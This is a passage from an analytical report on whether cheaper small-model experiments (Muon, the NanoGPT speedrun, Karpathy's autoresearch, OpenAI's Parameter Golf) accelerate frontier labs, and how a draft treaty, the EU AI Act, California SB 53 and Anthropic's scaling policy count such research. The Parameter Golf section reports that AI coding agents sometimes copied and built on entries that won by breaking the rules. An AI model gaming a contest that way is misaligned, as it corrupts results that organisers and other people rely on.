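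Results differ widely even at a single size. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports losses for 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture of data as in the first study. At 20 tokens per parameter, the loss was 2.943 with AdamW and 2.895 with Muon. With eight times as much text, AdamW reached 2.801. Interpolating between the two AdamW results suggests that AdamW would have needed up to twice as much text to match Muon, far more than the 1.1 times in the first study. The experiment wasn't designed to measure speed-ups, and less thorough tuning of AdamW could account for much of the gap.

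Theory doesn't settle whether an optimizer's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the advantage of optimizers like Muon should grow with network size. The paper suggests that the advantage might shrink in practice because larger networks may learn to do part of the optimizer's job.

Muon is therefore a doubtful example of a technique that helps only at small scale. The developers of Kimi K2 used a variant of it for a model with a trillion parameters, although nobody has published the same run with AdamW. Lion and Signum are better examples. These cruder optimizers use only the sign of each parameter's update and ignore its size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, with large batches, they could beat AdamW in small models but lost this advantage in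 a model with 720 million parameters. A lab could use them to speed up very small runs, but as the previous sections showed, those runs probably take up little of its compute.

A gain in pretraining can also disappear after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a narrower set of examples. Muon had the advantage over AdamW in pretraining, but Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once the models had seen enough text in pretraining, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. A lab that compared the two only on pretraining loss would miss the reversal.

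The Hyperball result suggests that a technique whose gains fade with scale may not stay limited to small models for long. Once researchers understand why the gains fade, they may be able to fix the technique, and a lab can then use it in the final run as well. It would benefit that run directly, and a test at the largest scale would detect the gain.

### Do the biggest advances need large runs?

If the most valuable ideas help only large models, making small runs cheaper won't help a lab find them. As discussed earlier, Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to such ideas, which he calls compute-dependent. His main example, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), is the transformer, which he credits with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. His team tested three advances that he considers compute-independent, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the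 part of a transformer that relates words to each other. Together, the three advances gave about a 3.5-fold gain in a small model. Josephson concludes that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Josephson's post that small experiments are useful if they can find ideas that work at large scale, even if those ideas don't work equally well at both scales. The 10^19 operations he estimated for the original transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention papers would take about seven hours on one H100 chip at 40% utilization. He thinks the first successful tests probably used 5 to 100 times less compute.

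Greenblatt also argued that small experiments can still be informative when a technique's gain grows with scale, as long as it grows predictably. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and developers can calculate the saving for a large model without training one. Other advances might have no effect at small scale, or even do harm, but researchers could in principle still predict a large gain from how the results change with model size.

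Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support Greenblatt's claim about discovery. The transformer already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at around 10^15 operations, which an H100 can do in a few seconds. This advantage grew with scale, but it was large enough to see even in runs this small. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which are much older than the H100. They also showed how fast the advantage was growing, which a lab would need to know to predict the gain in a larger model.

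Greenblatt's case for predictability is weaker. From their small models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Other researchers had estimated 60 times, and Josephson's team 20 to 50 times. These estimates agree reasonably well for such small experiments, but extending the curves to 2023 means predicting runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute as the largest in the study. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from the advances they included at 3,360 times. That total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times when they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction and kept the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed.

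They also knew in hindsight which design to test, and could use settings that other researchers had refined for years. Kaplan and his colleagues lacked that hindsight, and although they extrapolated carefully from small models, they still got the wrong answer. Greenblatt acknowledges that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention are unrepresentative because large single advances are easy to spot. He finds it quite plausible that the methods labs now keep secret are much harder to predict from small runs.

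Small runs can show that an idea is promising, but a lab often needs runs at several sizes to learn how much it helps. A technique whose gain shrinks with scale can distort that measurement. Suppose a new architecture's gain rises from 1.1 times at 130 million parameters to 1.3 times at 1.2 billion. If a lab trains it with an optimizer whose gain falls from 1.4 to 1.1 times over the same range, and compares the results with older ones from AdamW, the combined gain appears to fall from 1.54 to 1.43 times. The lab might then reject an architecture that gets better with scale. To avoid this, it would have to retrain its baseline models with the new optimizer, which would use some of the compute the optimizer saved.

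### A faster optimizer used only in small runs

Suppose a lab plans to use AdamW in its final run but uses Muon in its small runs. The less favorable set of speed-ups for Muon is 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, 1.3 at 300 and 520 million, and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. With these speed-ups, if the lab tests each idea at all four sizes with 20 tokens per parameter, Muon saves only 12% of the compute, because the largest run takes 79% of the total and gets the smallest speed-up. If the lab tests ideas only at 130 million parameters, Muon saves 29%, so the lab can test 140 ideas with the compute it would otherwise need for 100.

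By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for the best of n options, those extra tests are worth about 5% if the small runs still predict the final run as well. They may not, because the lab now has to assume that the best option with Muon is also the best with AdamW. If the errors from changing optimizers are independent of those from changing model size, the two correlations multiply. The correlation between the Muon and AdamW rankings would then have to be about 0.96 or higher, or the lab would lose more from worse choices than it gained from extra tests. For a technique that halved the cost of each run, the threshold would be about 0.91.

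No published study appears to have ranked options in small models with one optimizer and then checked the ranking in large models trained with another. The closest is Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, who compared optimizers at a single size. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, presented in four different ways. These were the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

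| Training recipe | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout, with errors on mathematics counted double | 31.24 | 38.59 |
| Mixed throughout | 21.91 | 27.67 |
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 18.35 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The best and worst recipes were the same with both optimizers, but the middle two changed places. A lab deciding whether to save the mathematics for last or mix it in throughout would have gotten opposite answers depending on the optimizer. The rank correlation is 0.8, well below the threshold of 0.96. With only four recipes and a single run of each, this is weak evidence about how often rankings change, but it shows that a choice can depend on the optimizer even when model size and data stay the same.

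Other design choices also depend on the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues found that the most efficient ratio of training text to model size was 9.6 tokens per parameter with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and 7.4 with Muon. A lab that found the ratio with Muon but trained its final model with Adam would make the model about 14% too large for its compute budget. This would raise the loss only slightly, because loss changes slowly near the best ratio. Errors in weight decay matter more. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the best value was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a lab could not just copy the setting from one to the other.

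The choice of optimizer may also change how architectures rank. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Adam makes transformers more efficient, whereas developers of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers. A lab that compared the two designs using plain gradient descent would have underestimated the transformer. It would probably still have ranked the transformer first, because in the paper's small experiments the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times, while AdamW's advantage over gradient descent was 1.67 times. The wrong optimizer is most likely to mislead a lab when the options are close, and most of the changes that labs test are small.

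A lab can limit the risk by using the faster optimizer only for the first round. With a budget of 100 standard runs, it could use 90 of them for 126 runs with Muon and the other 10 to retrain the 10 best options with AdamW, then choose among those 10. An option that does well only with AdamW might still drop out in the first round, but the lab would no longer pick a winner that does well only with Muon. It would test 26% more options than with AdamW alone, instead of 40% more.

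### Speed-ups that leave the learning unchanged

Pure software speed-ups avoid this problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite FlashAttention as an example. If such software makes a small run finish 1.4 times as fast, a lab can test 140 options instead of 100 and gets the full 5% benefit in the example above. Unlike FlashAttention, which works at every scale, the single-chip software described earlier speeds up only small models, but it avoids the problem too.

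Optimizers may save less time than they save in training steps. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, of a type used to generate images. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size. But each Muon step took longer, so AdamW reached the same loss sooner for much of the training. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that the extra running time of SOAP, another optimizer, grew with model size. Software that makes these steps faster would save more time without changing what the model learns.

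Faster hardware or software leaves a model's learning unchanged only if the lab keeps the same training settings, but it often gives the lab a reason to change the batch size, which can change an experiment's result. The two large optimizer comparisons of 2025 disagreed on whether Muon was better than another optimizer, MARS. One of them, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attributes this mostly to batch size. Its experiments used 128 chips, which needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to stay busy. The other comparison appears to have used at most eight chips for most of its work, and its most thoroughly tuned runs had batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens.

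*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) found a similar reversal within a single set of experiments. A variant of SOAP did best at batch sizes of 512,000 and 1 million, but Shampoo overtook it at 2 million. If new software makes a different batch size more efficient for small runs, switching to that size may change how the optimizers a lab is testing rank.

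## What became of findings from small-model projects

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, provided the starting code in 2024, which took 45 minutes. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, when the record stood at 1.43 minutes.

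### Muon's path to very large models

Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, and his collaborators introduced the Muon optimizer with the contest's third record. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that it made the record 1.35 times faster. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai later adopted it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. DeepSeek, also Chinese, then used it to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, on 33 trillion tokens of text, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 10^25 operations, roughly a million times as many as the 45-minute run the speedrun started from.

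Using Muon at that size took extra engineering. Developers can divide AdamW's work among chips in almost any way, but Muon needs the complete update for a weight matrix in one place, so DeepSeek designed a scheme for splitting Muon's data among its chips. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster learning and more stable training, though the paper's introduction gives no figure for either.

This is a direct benefit, since these companies used Muon in their final runs. They probably benefited indirectly too, because an optimizer that works at every size also makes small runs cheaper, but they have published nothing that separates the two benefits. The case also shows that the scale at which a technique is found is a poor guide to the scale at which it works. In 2024, Jordan and his collaborators had tested Muon on a tiny image classifier and on language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters,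 so a regulator or funder might reasonably have classified it as small-model research.

Jordan trusts such contests more than papers. The blogger varunneal quotes him as saying that he sees no relationship between good-looking published results for a new optimizer and whether it works, and "I only trust speedruns." He has a point, because poor settings for AdamW explained much of the advantage that earlier papers claimed for its rivals. In a speedrun, a new optimizer has to beat a recipe that dozens of people have tried to improve, though it is tested at only one model size.

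It is less clear that Muon helped the leading labs. DeepSeek estimates that its model trails the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. If those labs already had an optimizer as good as Muon, publishing Muon mainly helped their competitors catch up.

### What else a lab could take from the speedrun

Most of the 31-fold speed-up came from ideas that contestants took from elsewhere. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas contestants copied directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Record 12, for example, was about 30% faster mainly because the contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. One of the later inventions, which gives the model extra information about each pair of neighboring tokens, builds partly on earlier work by DeepSeek.

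Muon alone accounts for a factor of 1.35 in the 1.6-fold speedup, so all the other inventions together made training about 1.2 times faster. A lab that already used Muon and the published literature could hope for roughly that gain in its smallest runs, plus any gains from adaptations it had missed. If those runs took 5% of its experiment compute, making them 1.2 times faster would free less than 1% of the total.

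The gains might be more useful if they held at the model sizes labs use for most of their testing, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the study of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, found that the speedrun's gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. The speedrun has a second track for a 350-million-parameter model, where most of the progress came from applying the small track's improvements all at once.

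Gundlach notes that Jordan does not expect all of the techniques to scale to larger models, and he suspects that some work only at one particular size. One contributor found that a run went faster with 64 of a certain kind of adjustable number than with 56 or 72, probably because 64 divided more conveniently among the eight chips. Another speed-up is much more general because it works for a matrix of any size. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The result is symmetric, so the software can compute half of it and copy the rest.

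Earlier sections argued that the safest ways to speed up a lab's experiments leave the learning unchanged. Such changes seem to have contributed little to the speedrun. Gundlach estimates that its progress came almost entirely from using fewer operations, and that better use of the chips accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. (He relied on AI tools to estimate the operations, and Karpathy's original code was already well optimized.) A lab that copied the speedrun's recipe for its own small runs would therefore mostly be changing what its models learn, and would have to check that the same methods still came out best in its experiments.

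### The objection that labs already have these methods

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR Dropped by 20% in 3 Months*, a 2025 post by a speedrun contributor, describes ten recent improvements to the training method and several to the software. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI. One commenter objected that the forum should not help advance openly published research on AI capabilities, even slightly, and that a good post on the subject was worse than a bad one. Another said they had followed such work for years but avoided publishing their thoughts on it so as not to push the field forward.

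The contributor replied that most of the improvements were their own and "pretty surface level". They had been looking at language models for only six months, in their free time, and expected the research frontier at labs to be "substantially ahead". They compared worrying about the post to debating whether an 11th-grade chemistry class would encourage the creation of nuclear weapons.

A commenter answered that AI is more like biology, a field so wide that a bright student might stumble on something new and dangerous. But they compared the speedrun to a hobbyist's better method for growing a common, harmless bacterium, and thought it quite unlikely to help well-funded companies. They suggested that contributors watch for when their work gets close to something new that labs might use.

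The contributor was guessing about the labs, and had written in the same post that they didn't work in AI or have friends who did. The speedrun's history is also a reason not to apply the guess to everything that comes out of it, because Moonshot had already used Muon by then. But Muon was exceptional, and is METR's main example of a breakthrough among the 77 records. The labs' lead is a much better answer to worries about refinements like those in the post than to worries about breakthroughs like Muon.

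The exchange was about the direct benefit, but the objection also applies to the indirect benefit, because a lab that already has an equally fast recipe for small models gains nothing from reading about another. However, labs may have a smaller lead in techniques that work only at small scale. Reflection AI's acceptance rule, for example, gives its engineers little reason to collect techniques whose savings fade as models grow, while people who compete at a single small size have good reason to collect them.

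### Research when a run costs about a dollar

The speedrun also gives some limited evidence of what happens when small runs become very cheap. At $3.44 per chip-hour, the price Gundlach uses for 2024, a three-minute run on eight H100s costs $1.38, and a run at the March 2026 record time costs about 65 cents.

In a later analysis, METR interviewed two contributors responsible for 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all of their records. For six of those records, they reported an average of 24 hours of work per record, worth $3,600 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. If the six are typical, compute made up less than a tenth of the cost of their research. Most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

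METR estimates that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, and that this stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If the cost or length of runs had been holding the contributors back, one would expect the work to get easier as runs got shorter. Shorter runs may have helped, but harder problems may have cancelled the gain, since both contributors said the remaining ideas were getting harder to find. The estimate of hours is also rough, because METR had an AI model judge the effort behind each record, and its judgments matched the contributors' own figures only weakly.

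The speedrun suggests that the indirect benefit has a limit. Once a test costs a dollar and takes a few minutes, making it even cheaper does little for a person who needs a day to find something worth testing. Runs at a frontier lab cost far more, so the speedrun doesn't show that labs have enough compute for experiments.

Unlike people, AI agents can try hundreds of variations without getting tired. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 chips to improve the speedrun record. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so halving the cost of a run would have saved roughly 35% to 45% of the budget, compared with less than 5% for the two human contributors.

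The agents didn't find much, however. METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky results and found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while two older models hadn't made it any faster. METR expects that a more efficient setup would reduce the cost of the attempts but probably not increase the largest speed-up. The speedrun's maintainer said the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and that many of their changes would be less useful for other models.

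The AI company Prime Intellect had a similar experience on a larger scale. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The company made these runs on chips that would otherwise have been idle. A frontier lab could also make small runs on chips left idle between its larger jobs. Reducing the compute needed for those runs would then free compute that the lab had no other immediate use for.

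### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's own project brought this kind of automated research to wide attention in March 2026. It started from nanochat, his code for cheaply training a model as good as GPT-2. Karpathy wrote that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score in about three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019, and that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun's code (quoted in Willison, 2026).

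He then let an AI agent work on the training code by itself, in a setup he called autoresearch. As Schmid (2026) explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent edits a single file, trains a small model for five minutes and checks its score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. The fixed time limit keeps the results comparable whatever the agent alters.

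Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments, which produced about 20 improvements. For instance, it found that one part of the model spread its attention too widely because the code left out a scaling factor, and that Karpathy's settings for AdamW were not the best. The agent worked with a 12-layer model, but according to Schmid, all the improvements carried over to a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

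Karpathy used the new settings to train the larger model, so it benefited directly. The speedrun plausibly helped indirectly too. Its techniques let nanochat learn more in a given time, so each five-minute test got further. How many of the 20 improvements depended on this is unknown, and Karpathy was working independently, with a far smaller budget than a frontier lab has.

The changes were also small. Twenty improvements that add up to 11% less training time average about 0.6% each, far below the 5% that Reflection AI treats as noise. A lab with Reflection's rule would have rejected nearly all of them individually but accepted the whole set. To collect such gains, a lab has to run many precise tests and then confirm the gains together on a larger model, as Karpathy did. Cheap small runs are most valuable for this kind of search.

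Karpathy expects automated search by AI agents to spread, writing that "All LLM frontier labs will do this" (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). He imagines swarms of agents that tune small models together and apply the most promising ideas to larger ones, with people contributing where they choose. He conceded that frontier labs' code is much more complicated than his 630 lines, but called the remaining work "just engineering". Some critics replied that Google, Microsoft and others had automated parts of this search for years. Karpathy countered that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments.

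If he is right, labs could use many more small runs than their researchers could plan or read, and those runs might take a larger share of compute. That would increase the indirect benefit of making them cheaper. But his result doesn't show how well the agent's findings would apply elsewhere. A 24-layer model that trains in under two hours is a small test by a frontier lab's standards, and METR's agents, which had much larger budgets, got sharply diminishing returns on code that people had already optimized more heavily.

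### OpenAI's Parameter Golf

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran its own contest, Parameter Golf. Participants had to produce the best language model they could within 16 megabytes, including the code, trained for at most ten minutes on eight H100s. Many of the best entries used six bits per parameter, which allows roughly 20 million parameters. The cloud company Runpod contributed $1 million worth of computing. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, most of them with help from AI coding agents.

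The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. It can be calculated from the loss:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing by bytes per token makes scores comparable between models that split text into longer or shorter tokens. OpenAI's example model scored 1.2244, and the best entry submitted by the deadline scored 1.058, an improvement of 13.6%.

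Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analyzed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed changes through which participants submitted their work. They divide the contest into three phases:

| Dates | Best score at start and end | Average improvement per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 18–23 | 1.224 to 1.12 | 0.021 |
| March 23–April 22 | 1.12 to 1.064 | 0.002 |
| April 23–30 | 1.064 to 1.058 | 0.0008 |

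Progress slowed by a factor of ten after the first five days, although participants kept testing ideas at a high rate. The early gains came partly from correcting a deliberately simple starting point. One gain of 0.032 came from scoring each token with more of the preceding text as context, without changing the model. A lab that already has a good recipe is like the later participants, for whom each additional test yielded much less improvement.

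To find out what had worked, Paudel and Sheshappanavar identified 84 techniques and compared the average score of the submissions without each technique to the average of those with it:

Δ = average score without the technique − average score with it

A positive Δ does not by itself show that a technique helped, because techniques that appeared late in the contest show up mostly in submissions that had already copied everything else that worked. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the comparison among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, most of the apparent gains shrank to nearly nothing. The Δ for GPTQ, a method for rounding the weights after training, fell from 0.155 to slightly below zero. This doesn't prove that GPTQ was useless, because so many of the best entries used it that there were few good ones without it to compare.

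Some participants mixed the model's predictions with those of an n-gram model, a decades-old method that predicts text from counts of short sequences. This technique kept a large advantage even among the strong submissions, with a Δ of 0.080, compared with 0.180 among all submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar stress that this is only a correlation, since they did not rerun any submission with a single technique removed.

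Very few of the contest's techniques would make a lab's experiments cheaper. Many of the successful ones fit more parameters into 16 megabytes or adjust the model while it is being scored, and neither shortens a training run. A few could have wider uses, including a variant of Muon and a change to how the layers process their input. The contest's limits would still make it a poor source of recipes for labs, which have no reason to fit their test models into 16 megabytes.

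The gains OpenAI reports from the contest are mostly people and experience. Finding talent was one of its goals, and it calls the contest "a meaningful talent discovery surface". It also says it got a clearer view of how coding agents change open research. Hiring someone good at small-model research may speed up a lab more than any of that person's contest entries, but this benefit is neither direct nor indirect in the sense used so far, because it doesn't depend on the lab using the technique.

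OpenAI's experience as the organizer also shows a drawback of inexpensive testing. At times it received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for people to inspect, so it built an AI tool to flag those that needed human review. When an entry got an unusually good score by breaking the rules, other participants' agents sometimes copied it and built on it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions whose scores were so good that they suspected the models had seen the test data. A lab that used agents to run many more small experiments would need to spend more on checking them.

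OpenAI's account doesn't mention using any of the techniques in its own models or experiments, and the independent analysis covers only the contest. OpenAI does know how the best ones work, since it reproduced every record on the leaderboard.

### Why indirect use leaves so little evidence

Companies that publish technical reports describe the model they are releasing, so outsiders can learn that DeepSeek trained its largest model with Muon. Such a report might not mention a faster recipe that DeepSeek used only in its ablations. Even if indirect benefits, such as faster experiments, were common, the public record would consist mainly of direct ones. Labs that don't publish their training methods provide even less evidence.

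The record is also incomplete because it mostly preserves successes. METR points out that the speedrun's history contains the ideas that set records but not the failed attempts. Similarly, outsiders can count the large models that use Muon, but they can't tell which other small-model techniques labs tried and dropped, or why.

No one can say how much later Muon would have reached large models without the speedrun. Researchers had already developed related optimizers such as Shampoo, and one of the labs might have found the same improvement on its own. To measure an indirect benefit, outsiders would need to know which recipe a lab used for its small runs, when the lab changed it, and how many more experiments it ran afterward. None of the companies in these cases has published this information.

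## What rules and tests for efficiency research count

Suppose a new optimizer halves the compute needed to train models with up to a billion parameters but has no advantage at frontier scale. A regulator, a funder or a cautious researcher may want to know whether publishing it would help companies building the largest models. The simplest check is a largest-scale test, which measures only the technique's compute-equivalent gain at frontier scale. That gain is 1, so the optimizer counts as harmless under this test.

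A frontier lab could still use the optimizer to make its experiments cheaper. By the earlier estimate, its research would speed up by 1% to 7% if small runs took 5% to 30% of its experiment compute and their results still applied to larger models. The optimizer passes the test anyway, because the test doesn't cover effects on experiments.

The test can also give the wrong answer for the largest models. Only a frontier lab can afford to try a technique at that scale, so everyone else has to extrapolate from smaller models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have used Muon in models with far more than 7 billion parameters, but an outsider would have cleared it if they had trusted the curves that showed it falling behind AdamW at that size.

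### A draft treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict some efficiency research. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely. The treaty would also cap the size of training runs, but better algorithms would gradually undermine any cap. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today.

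Article VIII of the draft therefore lists kinds of restricted research. Two versions of it are circulating, and they probably treat techniques that work only at small scale differently.

The broader version is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that argues for such a treaty. It restricts "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" that would increase the models' capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Developing a model includes the experiments that lead up to it, so a technique that makes ablations cheaper improves the efficiency of AI development. But the technique must also improve a method used to create frontier models. A technique that works only at small scale meets that condition if the methods include everything a lab does to arrive at its model, such as proxy runs, but not if they include only those used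 in the final training run. The mention of "development" favors the wider reading, though a lawyer could argue for either.

This version also restricts "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", whatever the size of the model. The clause would cover a faster way to train tiny models on a gaming computer even if no frontier lab wanted it. Scher and colleagues explain the reason for the clause: inspectors can monitor data centers but probably not home computers. A rule written for that purpose covers some small-model research but misses other work that matters more to labs, such as software that speeds up small runs only on data-center chips. The NanoGPT speedrun is a borderline case. Its eight H100s are not consumer hardware, but anyone can rent them for about $30 an hour, so they may count as widely available.

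The version in Scher and colleagues' report is narrower and has no consumer-hardware clause. It restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". Suppose a lab uses 90% of its research compute for experiments and 30% of that for small runs. Halving the compute needed for the small runs would save 13.5% of its research compute, which is hard to call dramatic. The article also restricts only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It probably wouldn't cover most techniques that help only at small scale.

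The notes on the article describe a broader ban than its text does, one that "would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", including techniques for small models. A new international body would have to settle what the ban covers. It could reinterpret or change the categories, and it would decide whether to ban a type of restricted research or only monitor it. MIRI's *Summary*, a later overview of the draft, keeps the article's narrower wording.

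### Training limits that small runs never reach

The same draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. (The later summary adds a ban on post-training above 10^23.) A proxy run that trains 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens is far smaller:

6 × (3 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^9) = 5.4 × 10^17 operations

About 18,500 of these runs would add up to the monitoring threshold, and 1.85 million would add up to the ban. Ai2 used models of this size to choose training data for Olmo 3, and the models ranked the options fairly reliably. A full search with 75 runs uses about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than half a percent of the monitoring threshold. Even Hugging Face's standard ablation would have to be 37 times larger to reach that threshold.

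The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s could complete about a thousand of the 30-million-parameter runs a day, though utilization would probably be lower for such small models.

Inspectors might still notice what a lab learned from its small runs. Under the draft, they would check that training between the two thresholds uses only approved methods. If a lab used a faster small-scale optimizer to find a better architecture, the architecture would show up in a monitored run, and inspectors could stop the lab from using it even though the run would not reveal the optimizer. This would work less well for a better learning rate or data mixture, which an inspector might not recognize as a new method.

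Small-model research could matter more under the treaty. The largest legal run would use 10^24 operations, so a technique that still worked at that size would directly benefit the largest runs allowed. Small runs would also be closer in scale to the models they help design. One of Ai2's 1-billion-parameter test runs used about 1/1,700 of the compute the treaty would allow, but only about 1/170,000 of the compute in a run of 10^26 operations.

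A ban on this research would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible partly because few people can do frontier research, and they estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. But far more people can contribute to small-model research, and some speedrun contributors did so in their free time.

### Laws that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward this threshold, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer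 generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Experiments help a lab in almost exactly this way, so the compute for 100 ablations that lead to 10 improvements would not count.

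The words "by humans" may become a problem as labs automate their experiments. If an AI agent like the one in Karpathy's autoresearch passed its best settings directly to a larger training run, no human would have learned from the tests, and their compute might have to count. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

California's law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA copy), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention experiments, and the natural reading leaves out ablations because each one normally trains a separate model. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider how simple it is to apply and whether outsiders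 can verify it. Both considerations weigh against adding experiments, because outsiders can't see how many a lab runs.

Including experiments in the compute total would not solve the problem anyway. Suppose a lab uses 9 × 10^25 operations for experiments and 10^25 for its final run, or 10^26 in total. A new technique then halves the compute the lab's small runs need, and the lab uses the saving to run 18% more experiments, so the total is still 10^26. If it instead ran the same number of experiments as before, the total would fall, and the lab would appear to be doing less research.

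Compute thresholds also fail to capture direct benefits. If a technique halves the compute for a frontier model that would otherwise need 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the model drops below California's threshold without becoming any less capable. To know how much a technique helps, a regulator needs to measure research progress, such as the number of useful experiments a lab can run or how quickly its models improve.

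### Company thresholds for the pace of research

Some AI companies have promised to take precautions if AI speeds up their research too much. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a threshold at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1.

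On either reading, the threshold concerns results, so small runs that needed less compute would contribute to the total. But they would add little, because even if small runs needed no compute, a lab that used 30% of its experiment compute on them would make algorithmic progress only 17% faster. A company that reached the threshold would have done so mainly for other reasons.

The company also couldn't tell from the total why its models were improving, say, twice as fast as before. The cause might be better coding agents, more chips, new staff or experiments that need less compute. The threshold is about acceleration by AI, so the company should in principle subtract the effect of an optimizer that people invented. That requires knowing how fast research would have gone without the optimizer. To estimate this, the company could give the optimizer to randomly chosen teams and compare their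 progress with that of the other teams, much as Cunningham and colleagues propose for compute and labor.

Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, is meant to warn that research as a whole has become dangerously fast, whatever the cause. It wouldn't help a funder decide whether to support one project on small-model training.

### Advice for individual researchers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise researchers who want to make AI safer without making it more capable. They call an unintended increase in general abilities a "capabilities externality". They recommend first measuring how much a method improves safety, then checking whether it also improves general abilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their example is anomaly detection, or recognizing unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some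 methods improve it with little effect on accuracy.

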